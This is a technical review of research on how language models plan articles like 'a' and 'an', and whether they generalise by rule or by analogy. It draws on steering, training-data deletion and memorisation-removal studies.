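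The evidence is thin, however. If the question about keys was one of the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4 per cent. The control may also not hold for other models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is".

In the other row of the table, where the correct answer was 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in more than half of the attempts but never changed the number to 3. A vector made from two groups of answers can therefore change the word that agrees with the answer without changing the answer. The same could happen with "a" and "an", so an increase in "a" after steering towards "whale" doesn't show that the model expected a whale unless the experimenter also checks that the expected noun changed before the model wrote the article.

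### At what size does a model begin to plan its articles?

The studies seem to disagree about how large a model has to be. Hanna and Ameisen found reliable success with "an" only at 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present from 1 billion parameters. Kim and Lee report strong effects in Gemma-3-1b, which is about that size. Much of the conflict disappears because the studies measured different things.

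| | Hanna and Ameisen | Kim and Lee (main English test) | *What’s the plan?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Three models, 1 to 3 billion | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion |
| Task | Name a noun from its description | Continue Wikipedia sentences | Answer easy questions about 20 nouns |
| Cases used | All 458 nouns | Only those with the right top-1 article and next word | Questions that small models could answer |
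| Measure | Is the right article the top-1 prediction? | Does steering switch the top-1 article? | Does steering change how often each article appears? |
| Result | "An" above 80% only at 14 billion | 84–90% switched | Expected shift in every model |

The choice of cases matters most for Kim and Lee. They collected 50,000 examples in which Gemma-3-1b correctly preferred "an" and then correctly predicted the next word, so a model with a billion parameters can certainly choose "an". But they could search all of English Wikipedia and discard every failure, so the model's success rate could be very low. Many of the successes may also come from phrases that are common in an encyclopedia, such as "is an American". Hanna and Ameisen counted every failure, and their sentences require the model to infer a particular noun from a description.

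The quiz questions also came after one example of each article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's prompts had a single example, usually containing "a". That may have strengthened the small models' preference for "a".

A shift in frequency is also much easier to achieve than a correct top-1 prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering towards "eye" raises the share of "an" from 5 to 25 per cent in a small model and from 30 to 70 per cent in a large one. Both models show an effect by the measure in *What's the plan?*, but "an" becomes the more likely article only in the large one. By Hanna and Ameisen's measure, the small model fails both before and after steering.

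Hanna and Ameisen found that strengthening the noun's features helped the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters choose "an". This suggests that Qwen-3 has a representation of the noun that can influence the article by 4 billion parameters, although it doesn't use that representation reliably until 14 billion. The size at which planning appears therefore depends on whether planning requires reliable use.

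The definitions are more alike than the measurements. Like Hanna and Ameisen, *What's the plan?* requires a representation of a coming word that helps cause both that word and suitable text before it. But its results for "a" and "an" show only that a vector taken from the end of the question affects both the article and the noun.

The same kind of disagreement occurs with rhymes. *What's the plan?* removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. In every model, the new word matched the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the wording of the line had prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen found little benefit from the wording, but they kept steering the model towards the rhyme, which may have made the rhyme so likely that the wording could add little. The test in *What's the plan?* leaves the wording as the only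 clue to the rhyme, so it can detect a weaker effect. However, a line may also suit its rhyme because the whole couplet has one subject.

The results on instruction training also appear to conflict. In *What's the plan?*, steering had a stronger effect on instruction-trained models than on base models when the questions were neutral. But in Hanna and Ameisen's sentences, the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-trained versions. Both results can be true because a model's response to steering is a different measure from its accuracy without steering. An instruction-trained model may answer with the same noun more consistently, which would make any change to that noun easier to see.

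All three studies are therefore compatible with planning that develops gradually, but the evidence is stronger for larger models. At 4 billion parameters and above, Hanna and Ameisen connected the article to features for a particular noun and showed that most of the benefit from strengthening those features was indirect. The methods used at 1 billion parameters might have changed the article without changing the expected noun.

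Differences between model families may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models are from the Qwen-3 family, whereas both other studies use Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. Running Gemma 3 on the 458 descriptions would show whether it can choose "an" where Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters never does, or whether it succeeds only with quiz questions and familiar phrases.

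## Do models generalise by rule or by analogy with stored examples?

A model that chooses the right article for a word it has never seen can't have looked up the phrase, but it could have compared the word with stored ones. In Kim and Lee's test with invented words, the models may have applied a rule ("an" before a vowel sound) or chosen "an" because the most similar stored words take it. The pattern is so regular that both methods nearly always give the same answer. Researchers have therefore studied less regular patterns, removed relevant examples from models' training text, and removed memorised text from models' weights.

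### Two ways to turn "pepulative" into a noun

English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but either ending is common with adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous". *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to study GPT-J, an open model trained on the Pile. The researchers invented adjectives such as "pepulative" and compared the nouns GPT-J chose with those chosen by two much simpler programs, one based on rules and one on analogy.

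The rule program compares known pairs of words and forms rules from what the pairs have in common. From "sensitive" and "sensitivity", and "relative" and "relativity", it could form the rule "add '-ity' after '-tive'". It scores each rule by the share of matching adjectives for which it gives the right noun, adjusted for the number of cases, so a rule that is right for 900 of 1,200 adjectives may beat one that is right for 4 of 5. The program then applies the highest-scoring rule that fits the new adjective, which for "pepulative" was "add '-ity' after '-tive'".

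The analogy program makes no rules. It stores all the known pairs and lets them vote:

support for "-ness" = Σ n(w) × K(x, w), summed over all stored adjectives w with a noun in "-ness"

Here x is the new adjective and K measures how similar the two adjectives sound. The program computes the support for "-ity" in the same way and chooses the ending with more support. In one version n(w) is always 1, so each noun counts once. In the other, n(w) is the number of times the noun occurs in the training text.

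This matters for "pepulative". In the Pile, adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and only 27 in "-ness". But "pepulative" is especially close to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". In this table, the similarities and the frequencies of the other nouns are invented.

| Stored nouns | Similarity | Occurrences of each | Votes if each noun counts once | Votes if each occurrence counts |
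|---|---|---|---|---|
| "manipulativity" | 0.8 | 26 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 87 others in "-ity" | 0.3 | 10 | 26.1 | 261 |
| "manipulativeness" | 0.8 | 1,544 | 0.8 | 1,235 |
| 26 others in "-ness" | 0.3 | 10 | 7.8 | 78 |

"-ity" leads by about 27 to 9 if each noun counts once, but "-ness" leads by 1,313 to 282 if each occurrence counts. The two versions of the real program differed in the same way. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", as did the version that counts occurrences.

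### How well each program matches GPT-J

Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They fitted both programs to pairs of words from the Pile. For GPT-J, they used 12 prompts and took the noun to which it assigned the higher probability as its choice. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each program matched GPT-J's choice.

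| Ending | Invented example | Rules, nouns counted once | Rules, occurrences counted | Analogy, nouns counted once | Analogy, occurrences counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-able" | "tegornable" | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| "-ish" | "friquish" | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| "-ive" | "cormasive" | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| "-ous" | "momogorous" | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

For the regular endings, the programs always give the same answer, so GPT-J's choices aren't evidence for one over the other. For "-ive" and "-ous", the analogy program that counts occurrences matches GPT-J's choices best. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy.

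The analogy program's lead is smaller than that conclusion suggests, and it is clear only for "-ous". For "-ive", the rule program that counts occurrences is 2.6 points behind, and the difference is not statistically significant. When each noun counts once, the analogy program fits worse than the rule program for both endings. Even the best program disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten of these adjectives, compared with five in ten for guessing. GPT-J may use a kind of similarity that neither program measures, such as similarity of meaning.

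### The effect of word frequency

The results for invented words leave open the possibility that GPT-J uses analogy for the variable endings and rules for the regular ones. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues turned to real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as

confidence = log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that doesn't occur)

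In some rule theories, a speaker who knows that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" forms "selfishness" afresh each time instead of storing it, so the word's frequency should not affect the speaker's confidence in it. But GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about nouns that occur at most 10 times, for all ten adjective endings tested and with every prompt. The difference was largest for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete most. An analogical model predicts this pattern because it relies on similar stored words. Those words all take "-ness" when the adjective ends in "-ish", but they are split between "-ity" and "-ness" when it ends in "-ive", so the frequency of the noun itself matters more.

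This is good evidence that GPT-J stores something about individual nouns, even regular ones, but weaker evidence that it has no rule. A language model learns to give common words more probability than rare ones, however it forms new words, and this may account for some of the effect. The frequency test refutes a theory in which rules make storage unnecessary, but a large network has enough capacity that it could have a rule and still store the common results of applying it, such as "selfishness".

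People seem to give each noun equal weight, however often it occurs. Twenty-two native speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, and the analogy program fitted their choices best when it counted each noun once. It matched the majority's choice for 76 per cent of adjectives in "-ive", compared with 63 per cent for GPT-J and 44 per cent for GPT-4. Both models are old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones rely as much on the frequency of individual words.

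### Would the result carry over to "a" and "an"?

Articles make it hard to tell rule from analogy, because nearly all the stored neighbours of a vowel-initial word take "an", just as nearly all the neighbours of an adjective in "-ish" take "-ness". By Hofmann and colleagues' reasoning, both accounts then predict the same choices, and frequency should have only a small effect on confidence.

Their result would carry over only if a model's choice of article depended on how similar whole words are. Invented words could test this. "Zelephant" closely resembles "elephant" but begins with a consonant, so a model that relies on overall similarity would tend to write "an zelephant", while one that follows the first sound would write "a zelephant". "Ogiraffe" would test the opposite case. But if similarity is measured only by the first sound, an analogical model makes the same choices as the rule,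 because all words that begin with a vowel sound count equally towards "an".

Kim and Lee's nonce test provides some evidence against whole-word similarity, because their invented tokens had no close neighbours. The remaining possibility is a vote among stored examples in which the one coordinate they changed determines which words count as similar. Such a vote would be very hard to tell apart from a rule.

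The frequency effect would also have to occur with articles. An experimenter could have the model translate common and rare words, then compare how strongly it favours "an" over "a" before each. An analogical model should favour "an" more strongly before "apple" than before "aardvark". But a model with a rule could show the same difference if its information about how rare words sound were less reliable, so the experimenter would need to check that separately.

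GPT-J had already received "pepulative" when it chose an ending, but a model usually has to choose the article before the word that follows it. Analogy between words could therefore decide the article only if the model had already predicted the next word, as the features for "accountant" suggest Qwen-3 does. Otherwise the model would have to compare contexts instead of words, which Hofmann and colleagues did not study.

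### Deleting a construction from the training text

Another approach is to delete the examples a model could have copied and train it again. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in an early study, *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They chose the construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It appears in only about 0.02 per cent of the utterances in BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly what a person might encounter while growing up. They deleted all 2,448 examples that their search program found and trained small transformers on the rest, repeating some of the other text to keep the total amount the same.

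They tested the models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each one, the model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score was

score = (1 / length) × log(P(phrase given the text before it) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone))

so a phrase did not gain an advantage simply by containing common words.

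| Training text | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 70% |
| Without "a beautiful five days" | 47% |
| With "five beautiful a days" in its place | about 43% |
| Complete, but the model is a 2-gram or 4-gram model | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25 per cent, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. But the four comparisons share the same correct phrase, so they are not independent. If a model scored all five versions at random, the correct one would come first 20 per cent of the time. The result of 47 per cent is well above both figures.

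The search program could have missed some examples. To see whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the deleted phrases with a scrambled version, as if the program had overlooked that many. This hardly changed the results, so a few missed examples probably do not explain the 47 per cent.

They then deleted related phrases as well, to find the source of the models' success. Phrases like "a few days", where "a" also comes before a plural noun, turned out to matter, and so did sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat an amount as a single thing. Deleting both kinds made unseen examples of the construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although these look much more like the construction. The loss of text alone could not explain the effect, since deleting a larger amount of random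 text did less harm.

They also evened out how often adjectives and numerals follow "a" and "an". In BabyLM, adjectives do so about 14.6 times as often as numerals, which could be enough to make "a beautiful five" seem better than "a five beautiful". The change lowered the transformers' scores substantially. It also lowered the scores of a 4-gram model, so part of the transformers' success may come from simple counts of neighbouring words.

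These results rule out exact lookup for this construction, but they are consistent with both rule and analogy. The models could have learned an abstract rule about amounts from "a few days", or treated "a beautiful five days" as similar to that phrase. Misra and Mahowald also found that models learned the construction better from varied examples than from repetitive ones. Both accounts can explain this, because varied examples support a broader rule and also give the model more stored examples similar to a new phrase.

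### Later deletion studies

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified helpful sentences by calculation. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in English, such as the agreement between "adults" and "themselves". For each pattern, they estimated how much every training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the correct form. The estimate compares how training on the sentence would change the model's parameters with the change that would strengthen the preference. They set aside sentences that contain the pattern, deleted the 60,000 most helpful of the others (about 2.5 per cent of the text), and trained a new model.

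Deleting the helpful sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting a matched random group, for all 15 patterns and in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The helpful sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random ones did, but they were 4.7 times as likely, at the median, to meet some of the structural conditions that define the pattern. Similar wording is therefore a poor explanation for the effect. However, the largest losses generally came from patterns that the models had not learned well in the first place.

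Dai and colleagues show that models generalise from sentences with a related structure, but their method can't distinguish between a model that learned a rule from those sentences and one that compares new sentences with them. They measure a training sentence's influence by its similarity to the test example, and deleting the most similar sentences should make either kind of model perform worse.

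Other work has found limits to such generalisation. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested models on the phrase "let alone", as in "He can't walk, let alone run". Some models were trained on the complete BabyLM text, and others on a version with "let alone" and related phrases removed. It reports that the models generalise to the phrase's form but not its meaning. On a test of whether they put the two activities in the right order, models trained on the complete text scored only 4.9 per cent.

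In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed particular patterns from the training text and trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than earlier deletion studies used. They cite a conflicting 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, who inserted invented words into the training text. Models learned how to use such a word when the text showed it in the relevant pattern, but not when the evidence was indirect. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the models in deletion studies generalise, or whether leftover combinations of neighbouring words keep their accuracy somewhat above chance.

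### The missing experiment on articles

None of these studies deletes phrases with "an" to find out how a model learns the article. The experiment would not be difficult, because a program can find "an accountant" far more reliably than "a beautiful five days". An experimenter could choose 200 nouns that take "an" and 200 that take "a", and delete every sentence with "a" or "an" directly before one of them. Sentences with "the accountant" or "my accountant" would stay, so the model could still learn what the word means.

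Deleting 50 examples of "an" for each of 200 nouns would leave plenty of other articles to learn from. If one word in a hundred is an indefinite article, a text of 100 million words contains about 140,000 examples of "an", and the deletion would remove 10,000 of them, or about 7 per cent.

Deleting more or less of the text around each noun would help to separate the accounts.

| Deleted from the training text | Article stored for each word | Analogy with similar words | Rule based on first sound |
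|---|---|---|---|
| "An accountant" | Falls back on "a" | "An", because of "an account" and "an accounting error" | "An" |
| Also "an" before "account", "accounting" and similar words | Falls back on "a" | Weaker preference for "an" | "An" |
| "An hour" | Falls back on "a" | Probably "a", because of "a house" | "An", if other text reveals the silent "h" |

The middle row is the most useful because it removes the close neighbours but leaves thousands of other vowel-initial words in place. The experimenter should test each model twice, once with the noun already in the prompt and once with a description that leads to it. If deleting "an accountant" worsened results only on the second test, the model would be able to match the article to a noun it was given, but not to use its prediction of the noun to choose the article.

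### Removing memorisation from the weights

Training a new model for every version of the text is expensive. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead tried to remove memorised text from a model that had already learned it. They used OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public.

The method depends on how sensitive the model's average penalty, or loss, is to changes in its weights. If a small change to the weights in some direction raises the loss steeply, the loss is strongly curved in that direction. The loss on a memorised passage is strongly curved because the passage usually depends on very particular weights. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks nearly flat when the loss is averaged over a large amount of text, while directions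 that many texts depend on remain curved.

To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They split each table of weights into pieces that read one direction of the input and write one direction of the output, and estimated

curvature(i, j) = λ(i) × μ(j)

Here μ(j) measures how strongly the inputs vary along direction j, and λ(i) measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output along direction i. They kept the most curved pieces, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero in two of the three MLP weight tables in each of three late layers.

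Before the change, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent of the passages from its training text and 16.1 per cent of a set of famous quotations, while its other abilities declined much less.

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
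| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The changed model retained common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote the same correct reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

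The order of the tasks suggests that a model relies on narrowly used weights for recitation and on widely shared ones for reasoning. But a narrowly used weight need not store a memory. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the directions they removed could belong to a precise and sophisticated mechanism, which might explain the losses in arithmetic. Removing the directions also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

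They did not report a test of "a" and "an". If a model stored the article separately for each word, removing the flat directions should harm "an" more before rare words than before common ones. A shared mechanism for "an" would be used constantly and should survive. However, the method leaves the embeddings unchanged, and these already contain the information that Kim and Lee found. If the model still chose articles as well as before, that would not show that it uses a rule, because the embeddings could store the article for each word.

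### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on a dataset in which a tenth of the images had random labels. Before they removed the flat directions, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The original network had thus held both a general method of classifying images and memorised exceptions to it, and the exceptions had slightly impaired the general method.

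The rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues describes this situation mathematically. Each training case is a list of random numbers x. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a hidden rule:

y = sign(w · x)

where w is a fixed list of weights that the learner doesn't receive. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss. Half of the coin tosses happen to agree with the rule, so the share of labels that contradict it is ε/2.

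This lets us roughly compare articles with "-ity" and "-ness". If the rule is to choose the article by the first letter, 41 of the 8,975 tokens on Kim and Lee's list for Llama-3.2-3B are exceptions, or about 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.01. Of the nouns in the Pile formed from adjectives in "-ive", 35 per cent have the less common ending, which corresponds to an ε of 0.7. The comparison is only rough because the exceptions in English are not random. "Hour", "honest" and "heir" have a silent "h", and a model that has learned this needs no exception for them. Still, the comparison shows why adjectives in "-ive" reveal much more about stored examples than articles do.

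Earlier theory mostly treated the random labels as noise that a learner should ignore. Farné and colleagues test the learner on these labels as well as on the rule, much as a language model has to get both "an hour" and "a house" right.

A weighted vote over stored cases can use a single formula to apply a rule to new words and an exception to a known one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a positive total gives "an" and a negative total gives "a". The other stored words beginning with "h" contribute −0.7 to the total for any word that begins with "h", and "hour" adds 1.2 to its own total. The total for "hour" is then 0.5, so the learner writes "an hour". An invented word such as "hesk" has no stored entry, so its total is −0.7 and it takes "a".

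Learning the rule conflicts with remembering the exceptions because of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a learner from relying too much on single cases. Regularisation can improve predictions for new cases, but if it reduces the extra vote for "hour" from 1.2 to 0.5, the total becomes −0.2 and the learner wrongly chooses "a". Farné and colleagues found that only some measures of similarity let a learner apply the rule as well as possible and still recall every exception.

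Their model also makes the contrast between rule and analogy less sharp. It predicts by comparison with stored cases, yet on new words it behaves as if it followed a rule. This behaviour depends on how it measures similarity, and a language model learns that measure during training.

Wang and colleagues watched such a measure develop in small transformers. In their artificial language, every word of group M preceded a word of group N, and every word of group P preceded a word of group Q. They averaged the embeddings of M and of P, then tested the models on artificial tokens along the line between the two averages, much as Kim and Lee moved invented tokens along a single direction. Early in training, the models predicted N after tokens near M and Q after tokens near P, and the prediction changed smoothly in between. The models had therefore learned how to treat parts of the space that contained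 no words.

The largest of these models lost this structure after very long training on the same sentences. Even a token at the exact centre of group M no longer led to N, although the model still handled the real words fairly well. It had become more like a list of separate cases. Large language models usually train on most of their text only a few times, so the early stage is probably the better comparison for how they handle a new word.
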